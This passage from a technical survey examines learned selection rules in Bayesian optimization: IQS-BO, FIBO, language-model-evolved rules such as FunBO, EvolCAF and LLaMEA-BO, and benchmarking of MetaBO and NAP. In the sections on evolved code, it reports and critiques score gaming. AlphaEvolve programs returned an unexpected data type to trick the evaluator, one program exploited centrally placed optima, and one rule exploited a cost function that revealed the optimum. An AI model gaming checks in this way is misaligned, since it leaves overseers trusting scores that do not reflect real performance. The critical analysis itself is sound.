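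Copies seem to be less reliable in the cases where an auditor would most want to rely on them. OptFormer copied its most sophisticated teacher least exactly, and the BBO-Pile models matched the original optimizers less well on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Methods that improve on the originals, such as RIBBO and ZeroShotOpt, are also hard to audit because they combine several algorithms, so no single formula describes what they should do. When one of them departs from a particular hand-written rule, the departure could be an error or the improvement that the training was meant to produce.

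## Networks trained to predict the best candidate

A computer can evaluate a synthetic function at every candidate and record which one is best, which gives a network correct answers to learn from. Reinforcement learning provides no such answers, and imitation provides only other optimizers' choices. IQS-BO, which Geminiani and Klein published in October 2026, uses the recorded best candidates as training labels. It treats the choice of experiment as classification, with each candidate as a class.

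*BORE* (2021) had already used classification in Bayesian optimization. It trains a classifier on results from the current task and ranks untried candidates by the classifier's output. IQS-BO instead does all its training in advance, on synthetic tasks.

1. The software draws a function from a prior. The broader of the two priors that Geminiani and Klein used mixes Gaussian-process draws with functions that have narrow peaks, flat plateaus or uneven smoothness.
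2. It generates noisy results at points placed roughly as they would be partway through a real run.
3. It draws a set of candidates. About 70 percent are spread over the whole search space, and the rest are small variations on the three best results so far.
4. It evaluates the function at every candidate, without noise, and records the number $J^*$ of the best one.
5. A transformer takes in the results and the candidates, and gives each candidate $j$ a probability $p_j$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *cross-entropy* loss, $-\log p_{J^*}$.

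Training takes three to six hours on one graphics processor for problems with three or four adjustable quantities. In a real optimization, the software draws 512 candidates, the network scores them in one pass, and the laboratory runs the one with the highest probability of being the best. Other versions of the network also take a surrogate's predictions as input.

### What the loss measures

Let $\pi_j$ be the posterior probability that candidate $j$ is the best in the set, given the data. Geminiani and Klein prove that the average loss is

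$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)\big]$$

The proof is short. Hold the data and the candidates fixed. Many functions from the prior fit the data, and candidate $j$ is the best on a share $\pi_j$ of them, so the average loss for this input is $-\sum_j \pi_j \log p_j$. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_j$ splits it in two:

$$-\sum_j \pi_j \log p_j = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j + \sum_j \pi_j \log \frac{\pi_j}{p_j}$$

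The first sum is the entropy $H(\pi)$, which the network can't affect, and the second is the KL divergence. Averaging over datasets and candidate sets gives the proposition. Training therefore pushes $p$ toward $\pi$, just as it pushes a prior-data fitted network toward the Bayesian prediction.

The proof also requires the candidate sampler to use only the data and random numbers. If the sampler always included the function's true peak, for example, the candidates would contain information about the peak's location that no laboratory has.

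Suppose the only candidates are films A and B from the first section, where A has the higher mean and B the greater uncertainty. If the surrogate treats them as unrelated, A is the better film with probability 0.73. A network that gave each film 50 percent would have an average loss of 0.69. Giving A 73 percent lowers the loss to 0.58, the minimum. Because the target does not account for how much better B might turn out to be, the laboratory would run A, whereas expected improvement (EI) chooses B.

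### Why the network can only approximate its target

The network scores each candidate separately, so the odds between A and B are the same in every set that contains both. The true odds can change when other candidates are added. If A has a 73 percent chance of being best and B has 27 percent, adding two recipes almost identical to A splits the 73 percent three ways, about 24 percent each. B is now the candidate most likely to be best, but the network would still rank A above B.

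Geminiani and Klein acknowledge that their network can therefore only approximate $\pi$ in general. In this example the approximation is arguably the more sensible choice, since any of the three near-copies would do about equally well. The example also shows that $\pi_j$ depends on which other candidates the sampler drew as well as on the recipe itself.

To measure the error, the researchers drew functions from a Gaussian process for which they could calculate $\pi$ almost exactly. They compared the network with the usual alternative of fitting a Gaussian process to the data and counting how often each candidate is best in random draws from it. With 10 observations, the network's average divergence from $\pi$ was 0.13, against 0.35 for the fitted process. Ten observations are too few to estimate the lengthscales well, so the fit was often poor. With 80 observations, the fitted process was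 slightly closer to $\pi$ than the network.

A written formula can aim at much the same target. Wang, Zhou and Jegelka (2015), in *Optimization as Estimation with Gaussian Processes in Bandit Settings*, proposed a rule called EST, which estimates the height $\hat m$ of the function's peak and runs the candidate most likely to reach it. They proved that EST makes the same choice as the upper confidence bound (UCB) with a weight that sets itself:

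$$\kappa = \min_x \frac{\hat m - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

For the two films, $\hat m$ is about 1.12 and the weight is about 0.80, so EST picks B, even though A is more likely to be the better film. A readable formula may therefore fail to pick the candidate most likely to be best in a case where a well-trained network would pick it.

### Sampling the optimum's location

FIBO, which Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling*, learns a probability density for the location of the optimum over the whole search space, without a candidate set. It then runs an experiment at a point drawn at random from that density.

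To train it, the researchers drew functions from a Gaussian process, searched each one numerically for its highest point $x^*$, and sampled a dataset $D$ from the same function. They used 70,000 pairs of $D$ and $x^*$ for each number of input variables. A transformer summarizes the dataset, and a *normalizing flow*, a network that reshapes simple random noise into a complicated distribution, turns the summary into a density $p_\theta(x^* \mid D)$. The loss is $-\log p_\theta(x^* \mid D)$, and minimizing it brings the density closer to the true posterior for $x^*$, by the same argument as for IQS-BO.

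This amounts to Thompson sampling, because drawing a plausible function and taking its peak is the same as drawing a location from the distribution of possible peaks. If A and B were the only recipes, an ideal FIBO would run A 73 percent of the time and B 27 percent, while an ideal IQS-BO would always run A.

Random draws make large batches quick to select, because the software only has to draw more points. On seven chemistry problems with batches of 10, FIBO needed 0.14 seconds of computing, compared with about 12 seconds for a Gaussian process with EI. FIBO achieved 87 percent of the possible improvement and the Gaussian process 89 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

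Sutter and colleagues describe FIBO as equivalent to Thompson sampling, but their theorem shows only that training moves it closer to Thompson sampling, so the guarantees for the exact method don't necessarily apply. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that a small constant error in the posterior can make the method keep choosing a worse option at a steady rate forever. According to *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022), a small KL divergence in one direction, which is all that FIBO's loss aims for, doesn't rule this out. These are worst-case results for cumulative regret and don't show that FIBO does badly on average.

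*Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) presents a transformer that predicts both the location and the height of the optimum, and lets users enter prior beliefs about either. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (Park, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates the location with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to make images. One of its priors sets the location of the peak first and builds the rest of the function around it, so the correct answer is known without searching for it. The method still uses Thompson sampling, and people control how much it explores by changing the training functions.

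### From exploring to refining

The version of IQS-BO without a surrogate explores at first and then concentrates on refining its best results, even though IQS-BO's loss has no exploration term and this version receives no estimate of uncertainty.

Geminiani and Klein explain that after a few experiments, many of the functions that fit the results peak in unexplored regions, and a candidate there is the best one for every function that peaks nearby. Each new result rules out some of these functions, until the best candidate probably lies close to the best results.

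To measure the shift, they fitted a Gaussian process to each of 2,400 datasets and found the weight $w$ for which the rule "pick the highest $\mu + w\sigma$" best reproduced the network's choices. The weight fell from 0.56 after 10 observations to 0.04 after 100. It fell similarly when they fitted the rule to the candidates that were actually best. EI's weight declined only slowly. Srinivas and colleagues' schedule instead raises the weight, because their guarantee has to hold even for unfavorable functions.

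The network's inputs contain information about uncertainty. They include each candidate's distance from the nearest observation and a number that shrinks as observations accumulate. Uncertainty in a Gaussian process depends largely on the same things. The network learned to use these inputs by training only on the best-candidate label.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) had found a similar result in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer only to predict the best action in a task, such as which of five options has the highest average reward. When it acted by sampling from its predictions, it explored about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. They proved that this procedure is a form of Thompson sampling if the predictions are exact. Its exploration depends on the random draw, whereas IQS-BO always takes the candidate with the highest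 probability. IQS-BO can therefore explore only through the probabilities themselves and the random choice of candidates.

### Training on the size of the improvement

Geminiani and Klein trained the same network to predict expected improvement (EI) instead, to account for how large an improvement might be. This version explored for too long and did worse than the original in 84 to 87 percent of paired runs on ten problems.

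The variant did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process and EI, which suggests that it had learned its target reasonably well and that the target was the problem. Poor training seems a less likely cause, although the improvement is zero for most candidates and gives the network little to learn from. A milder change, giving every candidate partial credit according to its value, made the network greedier, and it lost 58 to 61 percent of runs.

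The hand-written candidate sampler mattered as much as the target. When points spread over the whole space replaced the sampler's small variations on the best results, the network lost to the original in 84 to 88 percent of runs, because almost none of its candidates were close enough to the best results to refine them.

### A prediction that serves as a decision

A separate program generates the datasets used to train IQS-BO, so the network's output for one training example has no effect on the next. Unlike MetaBO's training, this involves no reward and no optimization run. Even when the network learns to choose several experiments for one batch, training gives the first choice no credit for making the second one easier.

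In the earlier example, IQS-BO would therefore choose the safe recipe over the probe, no matter how many experiments remained. The probe is expected to produce a poor film, so it has almost no chance of being the best candidate. IQS-BO collects information when it tries uncertain recipes, but only as a side effect.

The network's output is still a decision, because the laboratory tests whichever candidate ranks highest. The system selects good films only because the software labels the best candidate in each training example. If it labeled the worst instead, the same network and loss would produce a system that selects bad films. The network could predict accurately in either case, so the people who write the labeling step choose which kind of film the system selects.

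Hand-written rules are transparent in several senses, and these networks best preserve one of them, the written objective. Anyone can read what each score is supposed to be and inspect the program that defines the prior. Nobody can recompute the score by hand, but unlike a MetaBO score, it can be wrong. When the surrogate is a Gaussian process, *Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum* (2024) gives a way to calculate the probability that each member of a finite set is the best, and an auditor could compare the network's scores with those probabilities. Laboratory results are a weaker check because they show how good the chosen recipe was, but not whether one of the other 511 would have been better.

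A user can predict that the search will generally shift from exploring to refining, but usually can't predict the next experiment. The software draws new candidates at random each time, so an auditor needs the candidate set as well as the data to reproduce a choice. The proposition describes the output of a perfectly trained network, but doesn't bound the regret of the network that training produces.

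Geminiani and Klein name several limits. Each network works for only one number of input quantities and one batch size. When they used a network trained for batches of 2 to choose batches of 50, it achieved 44 percent of the possible improvement, while one trained on batches of 50 achieved more than 90 percent. The network also can't choose a recipe that the sampler didn't propose.

The objective is also myopic, and they suggest a future version that takes the remaining budget into account. That would be a substantial change, because a computer can easily label the best candidate but can rarely work out the best next experiment in a long run. Training would again need planning, a reward or another optimizer to supply the answer.

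## Selection rules written as code by language models

A learned rule can also be a short computer program. A language model writes many candidate acquisition functions as code, software tests each one on optimization problems, and the model then writes new versions of the best. The result is readable and looks like a hand-written rule. These methods need a language model only while they develop the rule, whereas the system that Ngo and colleagues built to choose among 12 existing rules calls one before every experiment.

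### How FunBO searches for a rule

Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues (2024), in *FunBO*, adapted FunSearch, an earlier system that evolved programs to solve mathematical problems. FunBO works as follows.

1. **Starting program.** The search begins with code for expected improvement (EI). Its inputs are the surrogate's mean and variance at each point of a fixed grid, the incumbent, and a spare parameter $\beta$ set to 1. It returns the position in the list of the point to try next.
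2. **Prompt.** The software shows a language model two stored programs, the worse one first, and asks for an improved version. The model was Codey, which Google trained on code.
3. **Variants.** The model writes 12 new programs.
4. **Evaluation.** The software discards programs that don't work. It uses each of the others as the acquisition function in a full optimization run on every training function, and gives it a score.
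5. **Database.** Working programs go into one of ten separate populations, called islands. Later prompts favor programs that are short and score well. Every four hours, the software empties the five worst islands and restarts each with a program from a surviving one.
6. **Final choice.** After 48 hours, FunBO takes the top 20 percent of programs by training score and returns the one that does best on separate validation functions.

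If $R_0$ is the simple regret at the start of a run and $R_T$ the regret after $T$ experiments, the score on one function is

$$\left(1 - \frac{R_T}{R_0}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{T}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the number of experiments the rule needed to reach the optimum, or $T$ if it never did. In the code, the optimum is the best point on the grid. A rule that cuts regret by 99 percent but never hits that exact point scores 0.99, while one that hits it after 15 of 30 experiments scores 1.5. The score therefore strongly rewards landing on one particular grid point.

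### What a discovered rule looks like

For one test, Aglietti and colleagues trained FunBO on 25 functions drawn from Gaussian processes. The code it found has four steps:

1. Compute $z$, the distance between the predicted mean and the incumbent in units of $\sigma$.
2. Compute EI and square it.
3. Divide by $\big(1 + (z/\beta)^2\sigma\big)^2$.
4. Return the candidate with the highest value.

EI has a derivation, and $z$ has a clear statistical meaning. The squares have no effect on the ranking, because EI and the divisor are both positive. Since $\beta$ is 1, the rule amounts to

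$$\frac{\mathrm{EI}(x)}{1 + z^2\,\sigma(x)}$$

The divisor is harder to justify because it penalizes candidates whose predicted mean is far from the incumbent, even when the prediction is better. Suppose the best film so far scores 1.0 and two untried recipes both have $\sigma = 0.5$, with predicted means of 1.5 and 2.5. The rule gives them 0.36 and 0.27, so it picks the first, although the second has a higher predicted mean and the same uncertainty. EI would pick the second. Cases like this can arise early in FunBO's runs, which start from the worst point on the grid.

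The rule also depends on the units of measurement. For the two films in the first section, it gives 0.052 to A and 0.072 to B, and picks B. If the laboratory multiplies all its quality scores by 100, the values become 0.90 for A and 0.72 for B, and the rule picks A. EI picks B on either scale. This happens because $z$ is a pure number but $\sigma$ has the units of the result. Every training function came from a Gaussian process with a variance of 1, so the search did not penalize this dependence. A laboratory that rescales its results to a variance near 1 would mostly avoid the problem.

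### Lines that depend on the grid

Some of the other programs contain stranger steps.

- The rule for the Hartmann function, a standard test problem, passes its scores through a curve that turns every value above 0.1 into exactly 1. When several candidates tie, the code returns whichever comes first in the list. Listing the same candidates in a different order could therefore change the experiment.
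- The rule for tuning AdaBoost, a machine-learning method, finds the candidate with the best value, overwrites that value with 1, and then looks for the best again. It normally runs the runner-up.
- The rule for the Ackley function sets the scores of the first half of the grid to zero, so it normally ignores half the candidates.

The AdaBoost rule still beat every other rule in its test, and the Ackley rule beat the standard rules and FSAF, the network that adapts to new tasks by reinforcement learning. Ignoring half the grid may do little harm because the points are ordered so that each half covers the whole space, only more sparsely. It could even have helped in training if the best grid points of FunBO's five Ackley functions happened to lie in the second half. The tests would be unlikely to reveal that a rule depends on the grid's order, since they also used fixed, ordered grids.

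### FunBO inside and outside its training functions

Aglietti and colleagues looked for a general-purpose rule by training FunBO on three one-dimensional functions and using a fourth for validation. They tested the resulting rule, which combines EI with an extra reward for uncertainty, on nine other functions with one to six variables. It did better on average than EI, the upper confidence bound (UCB) and probability of improvement. All the rules searched a smooth function in much the same way, but on a jagged one EI and UCB got stuck after a few experiments, while FunBO's rule kept exploring and found the optimum.

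Other tests used new examples of the kind of function seen in training. On 100 shifted and rescaled versions of each of three standard functions, the specialized rules came close to or beat both the standard rules and MetaBO. On Gaussian-process functions of three variables, the number used in training, the rule analyzed above matched EI, and on those of four variables it beat EI. The rules for tuning machine-learning programs were trained on about 30 datasets and tested on 15 new ones. On the new datasets, the AdaBoost rule performed best, and the rule for support vector machines performed about as well as its competitors.

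These results come from a simplified setting. The researchers tuned the surrogate's settings in advance and held them fixed, and every rule chose from a grid, which had only 729 points for the six-variable function. The quality of the rules also varied widely between runs of FunBO, and it took several attempts to find one that worked across different kinds of functions.

### A rule that follows the cost

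*Evolve Cost-aware Acquisition Functions Using Large Language Models* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method, EvolCAF, to experiments that differ in cost. The usual hand-written rule divides EI by predicted cost. A later version, EI-cool, reduces the effect of cost as the budget runs out. EvolCAF used GPT-3.5 to evolve a population of ten rules over 20 generations, testing each rule on two mathematical functions with ten random starts.

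The best rule is a sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{EI}_s(x)\left(1 - \log\frac{s}{s_y}\right)}_{\text{improvement}} \;-\; \underbrace{B\,e^{-c(x)}}_{\text{cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar d}_{\text{distance}}$$

Here $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the results so far, $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + s_y^2}$, and $\mathrm{EI}_s$ is the EI formula with $s$ in place of $\sigma$. $B$ is the remaining budget, $c(x)$ is the predicted cost, and $\bar d$ is the average distance from the candidates to their nearest past experiments.

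Surprisingly, the cost term gives more expensive experiments a higher score. With 20 units of budget left, the term is −7.4 for an experiment that costs 1 and −12.1 for one that costs 0.5. Yao and colleagues present this as a strength, because dividing EI by cost can keep a search away from an expensive optimum.

But their training problems all used the cost function

$$c(x) = e^{-\lVert x - x^*\rVert}$$

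where $x^*$ is the location of the optimum. Cost is highest exactly at the optimum and falls steadily with distance from it, so a rule can find the best point by following the cost uphill. The 12 synthetic test functions used the same formula.

The researchers removed each term in turn, and their results suggest that the rule relies on this shortcut. The table gives the average final regret on three of the functions with a budget of 30.

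| Function | EI | Full rule | Without improvement term | Without cost term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin, 2 variables | 4.74 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 5.71 |
| Rosenbrock, 2 variables | 1.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.16 |
| Powell, 4 variables | 18.9 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 36.1 |

Without the improvement term, the rule considers only cost, budget and distance, and ignores the measured results and any prediction about them. It still beat EI on 10 of the 12 functions at this budget. Yao and colleagues took the ablation as evidence that the rule is effective. A more worrying interpretation is that the cost function reveals where the optimum is.

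The rule also did well on real tasks, tuning neural networks for three image datasets. When total running time was limited, it had the best accuracy on two datasets, while EI divided by cost did better on the third. Its preference for expensive experiments may help here, since larger networks and longer training often give better accuracy. In a thin-film laboratory where long annealing times don't improve the film, the same preference would waste money. Testing the rule on a problem where the most expensive experiments are far from the optimum would show how much it depends on expensive experiments giving better results.

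The other two terms are also less clear than they look. GPT-3.5 describes the rule as maximizing information gain, which suggests that it favors uncertain candidates, but the code multiplies EI by one minus an estimate of that gain. For a candidate whose predicted mean equals the incumbent, the improvement term falls by about 8 percent as $\sigma$ rises from zero to $s_y$, whereas ordinary EI would rise.

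The distance term is a single number that the code adds to the score of every candidate in a batch. It can't change which candidate ranks highest, but it changes the slope that the numerical search follows, pushing the candidates away from past experiments. The rule's behavior therefore depends on how the surrounding software searches for the highest score. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) reports that evolved code for neural-network components similarly began to use statistics of the whole batch instead of treating each input separately.

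### Evolving the whole algorithm

In *LLaMEA-BO*, Li, van Stein and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write complete Bayesian optimization programs, including the initial experiments, the surrogate and the acquisition function. The model started from a template and then modified the best programs or combined pairs of them, producing up to 100 programs per search. The researchers scored each program on ten five-variable functions, with 100 experiments per run, and gave a zero to any program that crashed.

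The best programs matched or beat standard optimizers on the full set of 24 functions, and some kept their lead with up to 40 variables. When tuning decision trees and random forests, they did clearly worse than LLAMBO, which uses a language model during the optimization itself. Li and colleagues suspect that LLAMBO's language model had memorized good settings for these common methods.

One of their best programs, ATRBO, considers only points within a radius $r$ of the best one so far and scores them with the confidence-bound rule. According to the published pseudocode, $r$ starts at 2.5 in a search space 10 units wide. After every experiment, the program multiplies $r$ by 0.95 and divides the weight on uncertainty, $\kappa$, by 0.95, within fixed limits. Reading the code shows that this schedule does not depend on the results, although the program's full name includes the word "adaptive".

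The schedule fits the training budget well. A five-variable run has 20 initial experiments and 80 guided ones, and the radius ends at about 0.04. The 40-variable tests allowed 360 guided experiments, and the radius reaches its minimum of 0.01 after about 108. For the remaining 250 or so, the program can only take tiny steps from its best point. That may help explain why ATRBO beat every standard optimizer with five variables but fell behind one of them, HEBO, with 40.

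Li and colleagues varied the constants and found that faster shrinking helped on two functions with many local peaks but hurt on another. Keeping the radius or the weight fixed often made results worse. They also noticed that a different program did very well on two functions from its first experiment because it sampled near the center of the search space, where both functions have their optimum. They called this cheating and excluded those functions from the final evaluation. Neither had been among the ten used to develop the programs.

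*LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (Laskaris, Brasher and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to problems with several objectives and generated about 900 programs. On 12 synthetic problems, the best program averaged 97 percent of the highest hypervolume that any method reached, compared with 87 percent for qParEGO, a leading hand-designed method. It also ran about 60 times faster than qParEGO. This program came from the development phase, not from the nine planned searches. On three engineering problems, it scored below qParEGO, but another generated program scored slightly higher than qParEGO.

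In *Advancing Automated Algorithm Design via Evolutionary Stagewise Design with LLMs*, Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026) return to evolving the acquisition function alone, but design it in stages. Language models receive feedback from one stage of the optimization before writing the rule for the next. They report better results than both hand-written rules and earlier language-model designs. The finished rule can differ from stage to stage, so a reader may have to understand several formulas instead of one.

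### Readable and understood

Laskaris and colleagues argue that practitioners can follow their search because each generation of programs makes a recognizable change. But one of their top programs fixed its own random seed, so repeated runs gave identical results. The researchers hadn't expected this and discovered it only afterward, then repeated the tests with five different seeds.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that programs evolved by AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, sometimes gamed the score more directly, by returning an unexpected data type that caused the evaluator to wrongly give a high score. Anyone who read the relevant line could in principle have caught either problem, but people are less likely to read every program closely when a search generates hundreds of them.

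Evolved code does better on some senses of transparency than on others.

| | Expected improvement | FunBO's rule for Gaussian-process functions | EvolCAF's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objective | The average improvement | A formula, but no stated quantity that it measures | A formula, with a partly wrong description |
| Score recomputable by hand | Yes | Yes | Only with the past results, the costs and the rest of the batch |
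| Foreseeable choice | Between two given candidates | Also requires the units, and the better prediction can lose | Usually costly experiments while much of the budget remains |
| Theorem | Mostly unflattering | No performance guarantee | No performance guarantee |

Evolved rules differ from standard acquisition functions mainly in how they are obtained. *Maximizing acquisition functions for Bayesian optimization* (2018) notes that, with few exceptions, acquisition functions are averages of some utility over the surrogate's distribution of possible outcomes. For EI, that utility is the size of the improvement. A user who disagrees with a choice can ask whether the utility is wrong for the laboratory or the surrogate's predictions are wrong. An evolved rule is selected for its score, so it may have no such utility to examine.

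FunBO's rule can't be ranking recipes by the average of any utility that increases with film quality. If two recipes have the same uncertainty, the one with the higher mean has the higher average utility, whichever such utility is used, but FunBO's rule chose the recipe with a mean of 1.5 over the one with a mean of 2.5.

That proof also supports writing selection rules as code. It needed only the formula and one numerical example, and the same thing would be harder to prove about MetaBO's network. Removing EvolCAF's terms one at a time showed that it relies on cost. Laskaris and colleagues fixed an indexing error in their best program by changing one line, without touching its surrogate or acquisition function. A laboratory could also recover EI by deleting the divisor from FunBO's rule.

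*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) rates algorithms created by language models as medium on both auditability and explainability, and lists no formal guarantees of good performance for them. A mathematician could prove a regret bound for an evolved rule, but the search doesn't favor rules that allow such a proof.

Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, propose evolving the ideas instead of the code. Their language model first states a design principle and then writes a program to test it, and the search keeps the principles whose programs do well. They show that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the program that does best on $n$ training problems and the best possible program is at most

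$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}$$

where $I$ measures how much information the chosen program carries about those particular problems. With five problems, a single bit of such information already allows a gap of 0.26. A general principle may carry less information than a detailed program, although it can also leave out details that matter.

A stated principle would also give people something to check besides the score. For EvolCAF, the principle might have been "expensive experiments are usually better", which a chemist could have questioned before running the code.

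## Whether learned rules choose better experiments

The MetaBO, NAP, ZeroShotOpt and IQS-BO papers all report tests in which their network beat hand-written rules. The network may have learned a better rule, but it may also have learned from data from past tasks that the hand-written rules were not given, used a better surrogate, or been compared with weak versions of those rules.

### The test problems

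HPO-B is a large collection of results from tuning machine-learning programs on public datasets. When an optimizer picks a setting, the software looks up the recorded accuracy instead of training the program again. If the setting isn't in the records, a statistical model estimates its accuracy from the recorded settings. Klein and colleagues note that such benchmarks preserve the ranking of optimizers, but that the estimates can be wrong for settings far from any recorded one.

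BBOB consists of 24 functions, which the software can shift, rescale and rotate at random. Some have many local peaks, and some are much steeper in one direction than in another. Researchers also use textbook functions and random draws from a Gaussian process. The draws favor ordinary Bayesian optimization because they satisfy the surrogate's assumptions exactly.

Tests on physical equipment are rare, and of these four systems only MetaBO has had one. The chemistry problems in the IQS-BO paper use emulators, neural networks trained on data from automated experiments.

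### How regret and rank can disagree

Geminiani and Klein divide the simple regret by the average regret of the starting experiments on the same problem, so they can average results across problems with different units. They report this ratio both at the end of the run and averaged over all rounds.

Average regret and final regret can favor different rules. Suppose the best possible film scores 1.5, the best starting film scores 1.0, and four experiments remain. One rule finds a film that scores 1.4 on its first try and never improves on it. Another finds no improvement until its last try, which scores 1.5. With regret measured as a fraction of the initial 0.5 gap, the first rule has an average regret of 0.2 and a final regret of 0.2, while the second has an average of 0.75 and a final regret of 0. Final regret is the better measure for a laboratory that only wants one good film.

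A method's average rank is its average position when the methods are ordered from best (1) to worst on each repetition of each problem. It ignores the size of the differences between methods. On ten problems with 20 adjustable quantities, IQS-BO had an average rank of 1.83 among seven methods, compared with 3.43 for TabPFN-EI, which combines expected improvement (EI) with a prior-data fitted network made for ordinary data tables. Yet TabPFN-EI had the lower average regret, 0.092 against 0.112, because it did much better on a single function.

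Rank also depends on which methods are compared. Geminiani and Klein included three versions of IQS-BO in the same rankings, so a competitor that lost to all three in a run could rank no higher than fourth. The paired *win rate* avoids this problem. It is the share of runs in which one method ends with lower regret than another after starting from the same data.

Meindl and colleagues report how much of the gap between a typical random starting point and the optimum each run closed, so 1 is perfect. (The formula printed in their paper gives negative numbers, but their results make sense if one adds 1 to it.)

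### What a fair comparison needs

Both rules should have access to the same past tasks. EI can use them only through the surrogate, so when MetaBO beats EI, the result reflects the value of the past tasks as well as the rule. TAF, which combines EI with predictions from past tasks, is a fairer comparison. On the standard test functions, Volpp and colleagues gave TAF the same 50 tasks as one version of MetaBO.

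The rules should also use the same surrogate and candidate list, because changing either can change which experiment a rule chooses even when its formula stays the same.

Learned rules should be compared with a current baseline. The MetaBO and NAP papers compared their networks with the original EI, which lacks LogEI's numerical repair. MetaBO came four years before LogEI, and NAP appeared in the same year as LogEI. The repair probably matters little when the optimizer picks from a table of recorded settings, as in NAP's HPO-B test, because it doesn't need to follow EI's slope. It could matter more on MetaBO's continuous problems, although EI's slopes tend to vanish on larger problems, and these had few variables and short runs. The ZeroShotOpt and IQS-BO papers include LogEI as a baseline.

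Finally, a network meant for general use needs to be tested on functions unlike those it was trained on. Klein and colleagues distinguish between new tasks with familiar adjustable quantities and tasks with an entirely new set of quantities. MetaBO and NAP were mostly tested on the first kind, which is easier. For the thin-film laboratory, an example would be growing a new material in the same furnace.

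### Replacing only the rule

Geminiani and Klein ran the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the rule. They took the version of IQS-BO that receives a Gaussian process's predictions and replaced its network with each of six written rules, keeping the Gaussian process, the candidates and the method of building batches the same. The six rules were EI, probability of improvement, the upper confidence bound (UCB), Thompson sampling, the knowledge gradient and max-value entropy search. They ran each rule 90 times on each of ten problems with three quantities, starting from 10, 20 or 40 results.

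The network had the lower final regret in 61 to 79 percent of paired runs, except against UCB, which tied with it when runs started from 10 or 20 results. UCB tied only with its best weight, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. When runs started from 10 results, the network's average regret was also close to that of EI and UCB.

The advantage depended on the functions used to train the network. For this comparison, Geminiani and Klein trained it on the broader of IQS-BO's two priors. When they trained it only on draws from a Gaussian process, it narrowly beat EI on final regret but lost to it on average regret, and it did worse than UCB.

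The network also received the raw results, not only the Gaussian process's predictions, so it could learn to correct the surrogate where the surrogate was wrong. A formula that receives only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can't make this correction.

Another experiment suggests that this correction explains much of the gain. It used 600 datasets from partway through optimization runs, each with 512 candidates. IQS-BO chose the best candidate 26 percent of the time. The comparison method again picked the candidate that was most often the best in random draws from a Gaussian process. With the usual kernel, this method found the best candidate about 18 percent of the time. When the software chose the most suitable of ten kernels before each decision, the method did as well as IQS-BO but needed about 50 times as much computation. The aim was the same in every case, so the improvement came from the better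 model of the function.

The candidate list matters too. On the same problems, the network beat standard software that maximizes LogEI over the whole space in 79 percent of runs. When choosing from IQS-BO's candidates, UCB beat that software about as often, and EI beat it in most runs. EI and LogEI rank candidates in almost the same way, so EI's success must come mainly from the candidate list or the batch method, both of which are hand-written. The network still had the lowest average final regret of the rules tested on these candidates.

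### MetaBO on a real pendulum

Volpp and colleagues tested MetaBO on a Furuta pendulum, a rod attached to a rotating arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the rod upright. The task was to tune four numbers in the controller so the rod stayed up for five seconds. MetaBO had trained only on a simple simulation that left out friction.

In ten optimization runs on the hardware, MetaBO consistently found a working controller in fewer than ten experiments, while EI and TAF did not reliably find one within 25. This large advantage carried over from a simplified simulation to a real machine.

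However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the methods had access to different numbers of simulated tasks. EI used them only through the surrogate's settings. TAF had 100, while MetaBO could draw a new one for every training run. TAF stores a separate Gaussian process for each past task, so it can't handle many more than that. In simulation, a version of MetaBO limited to 50 tasks did worse than the full version, so the number of tasks mattered.

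In two tests on tuning machine-learning programs, MetaBO and TAF learned from the same 35 datasets, and MetaBO clearly beat both TAF and EI on 15 new datasets. This is better evidence that MetaBO uses past tasks well, although each test tuned only two quantities, using a table of 108 or 144 settings.

Volpp and colleagues also tested MetaBO on simulated pendulums outside its training range, which was 75 to 125 percent of the measured lengths and masses. At 70 percent of the measured values or less, MetaBO did not reach a regret low enough to balance the pendulum within 30 experiments. It did better with long, heavy pendulums. Short, light ones move faster and are harder to balance, so part of the failure may be due to the task. Running EI on the same pendulums would show how much was due to MetaBO's training.

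### NAP and a partial replication

*End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes* tests NAP on six of HPO-B's search spaces, chosen to cover every type of model with as little data as possible. NAP and OptFormer had the lowest regret, and the two were statistically similar after 100 steps. NAP needed 2 percent of OptFormer's computing time to make its choices.

This comparison was fairer to EI than MetaBO's was, because the researchers fitted the Gaussian process to the training tasks before using it with EI. They also paired EI with a transformer trained on the same tasks. NAP beat this combination on HPO-B and when tuning 135 settings of a program that solves scheduling and planning problems. It was also ahead of every competitor on simulated antibody design and circuit design. Because the transformer used with EI had learned from the same tasks as NAP, NAP's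 advantage over this pairing is some of the best evidence that learning the acquisition function itself can help.

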